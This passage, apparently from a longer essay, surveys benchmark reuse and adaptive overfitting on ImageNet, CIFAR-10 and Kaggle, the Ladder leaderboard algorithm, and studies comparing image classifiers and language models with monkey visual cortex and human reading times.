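where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ the transformation that it learns. The block only has to learn a correction to its input, and the added $x$ gives the training signal a direct path backwards. ResNet's designers could therefore train 152 layers. AlphaZero's network had residual connections, and so do the transformers behind today's language models. Nobody had designed the technique for chess or text, so it is about as clear an example of a method that transfers as one could ask for.

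Researchers also reused networks trained on ImageNet. They replaced the last layer and trained the network a little more on a small dataset of their own, such as images of bird species or car models. The early layers had already learned features useful for other photographs. Kornblith had earlier studied 12 other image datasets and found that networks with higher ImageNet scores usually did better after this retraining.

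### How reusing a test set can go wrong

If researchers test many models on the same test set, some will score higher by chance. How much this matters depends on whether anyone looks at the scores between tests.

Suppose first that somebody fixes $k$ models in advance and then scores them all on $n$ test examples. The probability that at least one measured accuracy is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

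$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Here $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ limits the chance of a misleading score for one model, and multiplying by $k$ adds up the limits for all the models. If we accept a 5% risk that any score is misleading, the error is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40k)/2n}$. With 10,000 test examples, this is 1.4 percentage points for a single model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. The usual shorthand, $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, leaves out the constants and gives 2.6 percentage points for a thousand models. Testing many models therefore adds surprisingly little error, provided that nobody uses the results to choose or change the models tested later.

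But researchers do react to scores, keeping what worked and changing what didn't, so each score reveals a little about the test answers and influences the next model. The models then depend on the test set, and the calculation above doesn't apply. In the worst case the error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For the same thousand models and 10,000 examples, this is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32 percentage points, which would make the scores useless.

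Real benchmarks are reused this heavily. CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, has 10,000 test images. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to a count mentioned in Hardt's article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and each paper probably involved many unpublished trials. With $k$ larger than $n$, the worst-case error exceeds 100%, so the theory provides no guarantee.

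The worst case is also easy to produce on purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to climb a leaderboard without looking at the data. Suppose a contest has 10,000 secret yes-or-no answers, and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about half the answers right, but by luck roughly 500 score slightly above 50%. The contestant discards the rest, takes a majority vote among those 500 on each answer, and submits the result.

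The lists that survive are right only about 50.4% of the time on average. But they all do slightly better than chance, and their mistakes are otherwise random and tend to cancel, so a majority vote among them is right on about 57% of the questions. On new questions, the contestant would be back to 50%.

Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests and, like the Netflix Prize, splits its test data between a public leaderboard and a final ranking. In the simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 labels determined the public score. As submissions increased, that score rose well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

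Their remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder. It compares each new submission's score with the contestant's previous best. If the new score beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, and the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

This gives the attacker little information, because the attack depends on knowing which random lists did slightly better than average, and the Ladder reveals a score only when it sets a record. Each record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the number of lucky records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score grows no faster than about $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$. Again ignoring constants, this is 0.09 for our thousand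 submissions and would be only 0.11 for a million.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is what a leaderboard needs. The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, a few of the top ten moved by one or two places, and these differences were within the noise. Contestants with several accounts are harder to handle because, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

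### New photographs for old tests

ImageNet never used the Ladder, so the only way to find out how much damage a decade of reuse had done was to test the models on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, first tried this on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. Its makers had selected the images from a collection of 80 million tiny pictures filed under search keywords, and many suitable pictures remained. Recht and colleagues worked out which keywords the original images had come from and chose new images in the same proportions. This matching mattered because the original mix was sometimes unexpected. For example, the most common keyword for "airplane" was "stealth bomber".

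One researcher chose candidate images by following the instructions given to the original student labellers, and another checked them. They removed near-duplicates of the old images and ran no classifier until the new set of about 2,000 images was finished. Then they tested 30 models. Typical networks that had scored 93% on the old images scored about 85% on the new ones. The best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0% but still ranked first, and its lead over an ordinary ResNet grew from 4 points to 8.

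Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the experiment with ImageNet. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals, uploaded in a similar period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before. These are some of the top-1 results:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Old rank | New rank |
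|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress in scores. The contest's winners had already reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014.

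The order hardly changed, however, and a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old photographs came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Later models therefore lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. One would expect adaptive overfitting to have the opposite effect, because the designers of later models had more years of other people's results to draw on.

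### Why scores fell while the order held

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ is the error on the old test set, and $L_D$ is the error the model would have on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones. $L_{S'}$ and $L_{D'}$ are the same quantities for the new images. The last part, $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, is ordinary chance, which with 10,000 photographs should rarely exceed one point. The first part, $L_S - L_D$, is adaptive overfitting, and the upward slope is evidence against it. The remaining possibility is that the new photographs were harder, which is the middle part, $L_D - L_{D'}$.

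To check this, they built three new test sets from the same Flickr photographs. Each photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category. Compared with the original test, the models scored about 2 points higher when the average frequency was 0.93, 3 points lower when it was 0.85, and 12 points lower when it was 0.73. All three sets had correct labels, but the choice among them changed the scores by about as much as the full range of scores among convolutional networks after AlexNet.

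However, the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the hardest new set should have been about as easy as the old one. Logan Engstrom and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that selection frequencies are noisy. With about ten votes per photograph, some poor pictures get many votes by luck, so a new set that matches the old one on votes can still be harder. This is regressional Goodhart, though it affected the replication rather than the benchmark.

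Harder photographs lower every score, but why should they leave the order alone? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model. Give each photograph a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and suppose that the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

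$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

A harder test has a larger $\mu$, which reduces everyone's accuracy. The classifier with the greater skill still has the higher score.

They present this as an illustration, not the true explanation, but it fits their numbers rather well. ResNet-152's fall from 78.3% to 67.0% corresponds to a shift of 0.34 on the horizontal axis of the curve. Applying the same shift to the other models predicts 73% for PNASNet, 43% for AlexNet and 23% for the Fisher vectors. The actual figures were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%.

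The model relies on a strong assumption that a single number describes each classifier's skill. If one network were better at animals and another at tools, a test with more tools could reverse their ranking. The ranking held partly because the new photographs required much the same mixture of skills as the old ones.

### Kaggle and ImageNot

The experiments by Recht and colleagues could not completely separate the effect of overfitting from that of harder images. For instance, reuse might have inflated every model's original score by the same few points, which would leave the slope unchanged. Most Kaggle contests avoid this problem by dividing the public and private test data at random, so neither part is harder except by chance.

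Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In nearly all of them, the two scores matched closely across all submissions. In the four biggest, the two scores differed by at most about one point even for the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit.

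Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. Three of them had tiny test sets, one had data from only seven people, and one had not divided its data properly. Strict statistical tests detected signs of overfitting in other contests, particularly among the top submissions, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

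These studies show that the scores put particular trained models in the right order. But researchers could still have spent ten years designing networks that were unusually good at learning from ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building a dataset of the same size that was otherwise as different as they could make it. It has 1,000 categories, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 training images each. The images come from a huge collection of captioned web pictures. A language model chose them by comparing the captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

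Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. Because they knew which ranking they hoped to find, they could have been tempted to keep adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the rules beforehand and gave every network the same tuning budget.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best network scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet. If the field had competed on ImageNot instead, it would probably have picked the same winners. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that only ImageNet's size and variety may have made it special as a benchmark.

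This is the best evidence for Hardt's thesis that rankings, unlike scores, carry over between datasets. But it comes from networks that all learned from the same data. Language models each learn from their own data, and their rankings are much less stable.

Much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers, with Hardt, Recht, Roelofs and Ludwig Schmidt appearing on many of the papers, but other people have found the same thing. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania, Miller and colleagues, reports that Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou released a new test set for MNIST in 2019 and saw no overfitting.

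### Why there was so little overfitting

Mania and colleagues suggest one reason is that the models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong about a photograph. This happened 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 classified 27.8% of the photographs correctly, and all 66 misclassified another 4.7%.

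If a thousand models are nearly copies of each other, testing them all is more like testing a few, and there are fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs are enough to test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, with every score accurate to within one point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold, a useful but modest gain. Their much larger estimates require an assumption that real networks don't quite satisfy. Kaggle contestants used a wider range of methods than ImageNet researchers and still overfitted very little, although many of them probably relied on the same software libraries.

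Another explanation is that ImageNet has so many classes. A random guess among 1,000 labels is almost always wrong, compared with half the time for a yes-or-no label, so a submitter who guesses learns little about any particular photograph from the resulting score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

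They also tried to cheat on ImageNet. Their best attack started with a good classifier and considered only its top two guesses for each photograph, which turned the problem back into a choice between two labels. After 5,000 submissions, it had inflated the score by about 3 points, compared with a maximum of 32 under the $\sqrt{k/n}$ formula. Having many classes therefore does help limit overfitting, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Recht and colleagues found no more overfitting there than on ImageNet.

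Blum and Hardt suggest a third possibility. Researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old record, and ignore all their other results, are in effect following the Ladder. This sounds plausible but is hard to test, because nobody records what researchers do with disappointing scores. The Ladder's guarantee is also too loose to explain the facts by itself. It permits an error of around 6 points for 5,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 photographs, and the Kaggle gaps were much smaller.

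These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine them. Another reason may be that researchers were trying to build better classifiers, whereas the formula $\sqrt{k/n}$ describes someone who extracts as much information as possible from every score. Even Feldman and colleagues, who tried to do that, gained only 3 points. Roelofs and colleagues remark that, in the contests they studied, real progress was easier than substantial overfitting. That won't be true of every benchmark, and it is least likely to be true of one on which real progress has become difficult.

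### What the ranking leaves out

A correct ranking is only as useful as the task behind it, and ImageNet's task is sometimes ambiguous. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, about a fifth of its photographs have more than one plausible label. They give the example of a picture of a dog sitting on a street. A model can guess two kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier, all reasonable answers, and still be marked wrong. Some of the last few points on ImageNet therefore come from guessing which object the labeller had in mind. This probably distorts the scores more than the ranking, since ImageNot's labels are far worse and models ranked in the same order there.

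Shortcuts are a more serious problem. Networks trained on ImageNet rely partly on the background, which often correlates with the label, so a network might recognise a boat partly by the water around it. They also rely heavily on texture, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues tried to discourage by repainting the photographs in other styles. ObjectNet, a test set with unusual backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, lowers the accuracy of standard networks by 40 to 45 percentage points.

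ImageNet's photographs make such shortcuts easier to use. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt trace part of the problem to labelling, because people favour typical examples when they look at each picture and decide whether it belongs. When Shirali and Hardt instead selected pictures by their captions alone, models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

Stable rankings don't rule out shortcuts. If every network uses the background to identify objects, the one that does so best may rank first on ImageNet, on new Flickr photographs and on any other collection of web pictures in which backgrounds and objects are correlated. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in many ways, but it also consists of pictures from the web.

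To test whether gains on ImageNet carry over to practical tasks, Fang and colleagues took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with top-1 accuracies from 57% to 83%, and retrained them for six such tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, grading eye disease, locating proteins in cells, detecting melanoma, diagnosing diseased cassava leaves and classifying land in satellite images. The improvement from AlexNet to VGG, a network from 2014, generally carried over. After that, four of the six tasks showed little or no further gain. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of at most half a point on these four tasks, about one point on the animal task and about three on the protein task.

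This might only mean that the tasks were already close to their ceilings. Fang and colleagues could check this for the eye disease task, because it came from a Kaggle contest whose winning team scored 0.936. They improved their results considerably by adding more training images, distorting the images in various ways and enlarging them. Even then, a 50-layer ResNet scored 0.896 on the contest's scale and a 152-layer ResNet scored 0.890, although the deeper network is better on ImageNet. So there was room to improve on this task, but using a better ImageNet network did not help.

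Kornblith's 12 earlier datasets, on which better ImageNet networks had done better, all consist of pictures from the web. Even with web pictures, he found that networks trained from scratch did not fully keep their ImageNet order on some small, old datasets. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that connect images with text, found that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy misses changes in their order on other datasets. Hardt's thesis seems right for large collections of everyday photographs and doubtful for medical scans. Small datasets are also a problem, much as they were when support vector machines were ahead of neural networks.

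### What ImageNet taught about seeing

ImageNet's main contribution was a set of methods that transfer to other problems, and the evidence for this is much stronger than it is for chess. Convolutional networks, residual connections and pretrained features all worked on problems the contest's organisers had never considered. The scores overstated accuracy on new photographs, but researchers still found the better methods through the contest.

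ImageNot makes it harder to claim that the ImageNet contest measured an understanding of images. If models rank the same on cleanly labelled spaniels as on unreliably labelled football boots, the ranking depends very little on what the pictures show. It seems to measure how well a network design learns from about a million labelled web pictures. That ability is valuable, and perhaps one ingredient of intelligence, but it doesn't explain how people see.

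The new test sets also weaken the claim, common in the late 2010s, that these networks had reached human level. By some measures they had on the original photographs, but their accuracy fell by several points on the new ones. When Recht and colleagues gave people the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the networks, average human accuracy was about the same for old and new images. A program can therefore match people at labelling a fixed collection of photographs and still make more mistakes on different ones.

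We need comparisons with human judgements and with the brain, not just accuracy scores, to learn whether the networks nevertheless see somewhat as we do. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compared networks' measures of how much a distorted picture differed from the original with people's ratings. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their measures at first agreed better with the ratings, but beyond a certain accuracy the agreement got worse. The best matches came from shallow networks and from networks whose training had stopped early.

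## Image classifiers as models of the brain: when higher scores stopped helping

The networks that did well on ImageNet were also the best available models of part of the monkey brain. For a few years, a network that recognised more objects was usually a better model of the brain too, so engineers competing for ImageNet scores seemed to be advancing neuroscience unintentionally. Then higher ImageNet accuracy stopped producing better models of the brain, much as it stopped improving agreement with people's similarity ratings. Comparing these networks with the brain is probably the most direct test we have of whether chasing a score can explain a natural form of intelligence.

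Monkeys and people recognise objects using the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas. It runs from V1, where cells respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. A simple classifier can identify the object an animal is looking at from the activity of IT cells alone, even when the object's angle, position or size changes.

### Predicting a neuron from a network

Researchers show the same images to a network and to a monkey with electrodes in its brain. They note how active each of the network's units is and how fast each neuron fires. No single unit is likely to match a given neuron, so they look for a weighted sum of units that does:

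$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the neuron's firing rate for each image, $X$ the activity of the units, $w$ the weights and $\varepsilon$ noise. The researchers fit the weights to some of the images, then predict the neuron's response to images they held back. The score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and recorded responses.

Suppose a network has only two units, A and B, and the best formula for some neuron on the first batch of images is $5 + 10A + 2B$ spikes per second. The researchers then try the formula on four new images:

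| New image | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The formula correctly predicts that image 2 excites the neuron most, but its prediction for image 1 is far off, and the correlation is 0.63. Good networks predict the responses of real IT neurons about this well.

A real layer has thousands of units. With more units than images, some weighted sum would fit the first batch perfectly by chance, so researchers usually compress the activity into fewer variables before fitting. Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, by showing each picture many times.

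### When better recognition meant a better fit

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded responses to 5,760 images at 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Each image showed an object, such as a chair or a face, in front of an unrelated natural scene, and the object's position, size and angle varied. They also built thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers, and measured how well each one sorted the images into eight categories.

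The researchers chose the settings of 2,016 networks at random and found a correlation of 0.55 between recognition accuracy and fit to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They then used a search procedure to choose settings for another 2,043 networks that gave the best recognition, and the correlation rose to 0.78. The most accurate of these networks predicted IT responses as well as networks whose settings the researchers had tuned to the neural recordings.

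Yamins and colleagues then improved recognition further to see whether the fit would keep improving. They built a four-layer network that matched human accuracy on these images. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation that is not noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4. They also tested a hypothetical observer that knew every image's correct category and nothing else. It predicted IT much less well, so the network must have captured something about IT beyond the categories.

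Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) found a similar result with a different method in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They measured how differently each of 37 models responded to every pair of images, and compared these differences with those measured in human and monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Models that were better at categorising had patterns of differences more like IT's.

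These results suggested an explanation of intelligence in which IT cells respond as they do because the visual system developed under pressure to recognise objects, and almost any suitable network under the same pressure ends up with similar features. They also suggested that neuroscientists could get better models by waiting for better ImageNet entries. But this meant extrapolating from the networks of 2014 to much more accurate ones, which is where the extremal form of Goodhart's law applies.

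### Brain-Score

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison into a public benchmark with a leaderboard. A network's Brain-Score was the average of three numbers: its fit to 88 sites in V4, its fit to 168 sites in IT, and its agreement with human errors. The neural data came from two macaques. For the human data, 1,472 people on Mechanical Turk saw each image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. A network does well on this part if it tends to misclassify the same images that people do.

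Among networks below 70% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92. Above 70%, Schrimpf and colleagues found no significant correlation. These are some of their results:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Fit to IT | Match with human errors | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best BaseNet (a small in-house network) | 47.6% | 0.592 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
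| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |

The fit to IT barely changed over 35 points of ImageNet accuracy, although it was well below the noise ceiling of 0.817. Most of the improvement in Brain-Score from BaseNet to DenseNet came from matching human errors more closely. Accuracy correlated with the fit to IT across the full set of networks (the paper gives both 0.80 and 0.72), but that set included many weak networks.

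Some weakening above 70% is unsurprising because these networks span only 13 points of accuracy, and noise easily hides a relationship over such a narrow range. Schrimpf and colleagues also note that, with recordings from only two monkeys, they could not tell whether the networks had stopped becoming more brain-like or the data could no longer show it. Either explanation could account for a flat trend, but not a falling one.

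Another possibility is that networks had begun to outperform people, which makes their errors less like people's. Networks rarely did so in 2018. In 5,520 comparisons, people did clearly better than PNASNet in 35% and clearly worse in 4%.

### Newer networks, worse fits

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 104 networks from the Brain-Score website with three sets of recordings from inferotemporal cortex. The best fit to the recordings at each level of accuracy got worse as accuracy rose.

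They then tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two other monkeys. These monkeys looked at different points on a grid laid over each picture, so the researchers could map which parts excited each neuron. Again, the more accurate networks tended to fit worse. ConvNeXt-tiny, a small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the neurons as well as a huge ResNet with 84.9%. One possible reason, based on the maps, is that the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

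Linsley and colleagues considered two causes. The networks might have learned the wrong features from internet photographs, or they might have grown too deep to resemble the visual cortex. To separate these, they used a training method called the neural harmonizer. Players of an online game, ClickMe, had marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs that they thought important for recognising the object. A network's own importance map shows how much its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. The harmonizer adds a penalty for differences between the two maps:

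$$\text{loss} = \text{recognition error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between the maps}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count. (The full formula compares the maps at several scales and also keeps the weights small.) Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the others. They had ordinary architectures, so training seems to be a bigger problem than depth. They still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

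The new recordings are rather weak evidence by themselves, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the neurons came from areas that specialise in faces, which are not an ImageNet category. But the three older datasets did not rely on face areas, and they showed the same trend.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks and put the turning point at about 70% accuracy. By 2025, 111 networks had human-level accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet, and four did better than people. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Agreement with the ClickMe maps also rose and then fell, as networks began to rely on background textures and even text in the pictures.

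They blame features learned from internet data, and the harmonizer's success supports that explanation. It fits less well with their finding that, among the more accurate networks, no design choice explained which ones fitted IT better, including whether the network had trained on internet-scale data. If such data were the main cause, one would expect the networks trained on it to fit IT worse.

### Better text prediction, worse reading times

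Language models show a similar pattern. People tend to spend longer on words they did not expect, so psychologists use language models to estimate how unexpected each word is. They call this quantity surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If the model's expectations resemble a reader's, surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

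Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family on two sets of reading times. Within these families, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times, without exception. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names and overestimated how long they spend on words like modal verbs and conjunctions.

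Oh and Schuler think the larger models have memorised too much. For example, a model that has seen an obscure official's full name many times will easily predict the surname after the first name, while most readers will not.

Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested this by varying the amount of training text and the size of the model separately. Most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and more text then made the predictions worse. The amount of text was the main cause, although very small models also failed to capture human expectations well. Two billion words would take about 15 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break, so even the best-fitting models were trained on far more text than most people read.

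This explanation is more convincing than the corresponding one for vision, because Oh changed the suspected cause directly and saw the fit change. It also shows why predicting text well and resembling a human reader must eventually conflict. Training rewards a model for predicting the actual next word, whether or not a person could have predicted it, so improvement makes the model more like a reader only until it starts predicting words that readers can't.

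### Plateau or decline?

The vision studies had mostly used networks that other people had trained, which differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images. The fit to the brain levelled off, while the match with human behaviour kept improving. They summarised the results in two curves:

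$$S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. A training run of $10^{20}$ operations gives 0.44 for the brain and 0.47 for behaviour. Ten times as much computation adds about 0.01 to the first and 0.07 to the second. Even the behaviour curve rises slowly, reaching 0.9 only at around $10^{32}$ operations, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

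Training data mattered more than network size. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that extra computation should go mostly into training on more images. But training on handwritten digits, the kind of image in MNIST, hardly improved the networks' fit to the brain.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight datasets, including human brain scans and recordings from outside the skull. The models' fit to the brain data levelled off in all eight. Larger networks not used to draw the curves, some trained on about two billion images, followed the same pattern.

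They found no decline among the better networks. Across 142 ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, accuracy and average fit still had a correlation of 0.67. This could be consistent with Linsley and colleagues, who put the turning point at 70%. A set that starts at 40% includes many networks from the rising part of the curve, so the overall correlation could be positive even if the fit fell slightly at the top.

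A different measure, applied to recordings from the same experiment as Brain-Score's neural data, does show a decline. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, take two categories, such as boats and cars, and find the direction in a network's activity that best separates them. Each image's position along this direction measures how boat-like or car-like the network's response to it is. They do the same with the monkey's neurons and check whether the same boats come out as the most boat-like in both.

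The two monkeys agreed with each other at 0.57 on average, while 43 ImageNet networks agreed with them at only 0.29. The more accurate networks agreed less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and agreement. Adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network, also lowered the agreement, although it had improved the fit in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments.

At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from the measure. A fitted linear map can use whatever combination of units best predicts a neuron's responses and ignore the rest, so a network can keep its score as long as it has brain-like features somewhere, even if it hardly uses them. Qian and colleagues look only at the features that separate the categories. More accurate networks might have the same brain-like features as older ones but rely on them less when they classify. This would reconcile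 the results, but it is a guess. Some of the difference might also arise because Qian and colleagues used each network's second-to-last layer, whereas Brain-Score uses whichever layer fits best.

The plateau seems well supported, since it appears with many kinds of recording and in networks trained under controlled conditions. Whether there is also a decline depends on which networks and which measure one chooses. None of these studies found that the steep improvement of 2014 had resumed among the best networks.

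Training directly on brain recordings has helped only a little. When Gokce and colleagues trained one vision transformer this way, its average fit rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Using more images to fit the linear map had a much larger effect. The map is part of the measurement, so fit may rise because the map had more data, even if the network did not change.

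### Is predicting neurons a good test?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that the field was using the wrong test even while scores were rising, because a good prediction does not reveal which features produced it. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, such as boats and water, so a network that detects water could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to boats.

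Yamins and colleagues had guarded against this mistake by placing their objects in front of unrelated scenes. But a boat's shape is also correlated with its texture, and random backgrounds do not separate the two. Bowers and colleagues prefer controlled experiments, in which researchers test a hypothesis by changing one feature at a time, as psychologists do. Geirhos's repainted photographs, which separate shape from texture, are one such experiment.

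The journal published the article with 29 commentaries. Schrimpf and other builders of such models replied that Bowers and colleagues disputed the leading models without offering better ones, and avoided the public benchmarks for comparing models. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with much of the criticism and said the problem was getting worse as networks grew, but thought better training could fix it. Bowers and colleagues answered that they objected to researchers who emphasised successful predictions and played down failures, and that they had never proposed abandoning neural networks.

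Demanding an alternative model is fair when someone has to choose a model to use, for example to design a device that stimulates the visual cortex. It is a weaker reply to doubts about whether the network works like the brain, because the best of several models can still be wrong. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, argues that data support a claim only if the test could have exposed the claim as false. By this standard, a fitted map is a poor test of any one network, because nearly every network passes it.

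Some evidence suggests that the map is this lenient. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* states its result in its title, though the result holds only after the networks are trained and the map is fitted. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks fitted the monkey brain fairly well before any training, when they could not recognise anything. Self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels, predict V4 and IT about as well as networks trained to name objects.

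These findings weaken the explanation that Yamins and colleagues proposed. Training a network to recognise objects is one way to get features that predict IT, but evidently not the only way, and part of the fit comes from the convolutional design. The research still shows that a layered network trained on natural images learns features that partly match those in a monkey's brain, which is more than chess tournaments or ImageNet scores taught anyone about natural intelligence. Researchers found this by comparing recordings from neurons with networks that came out of the competition for scores.

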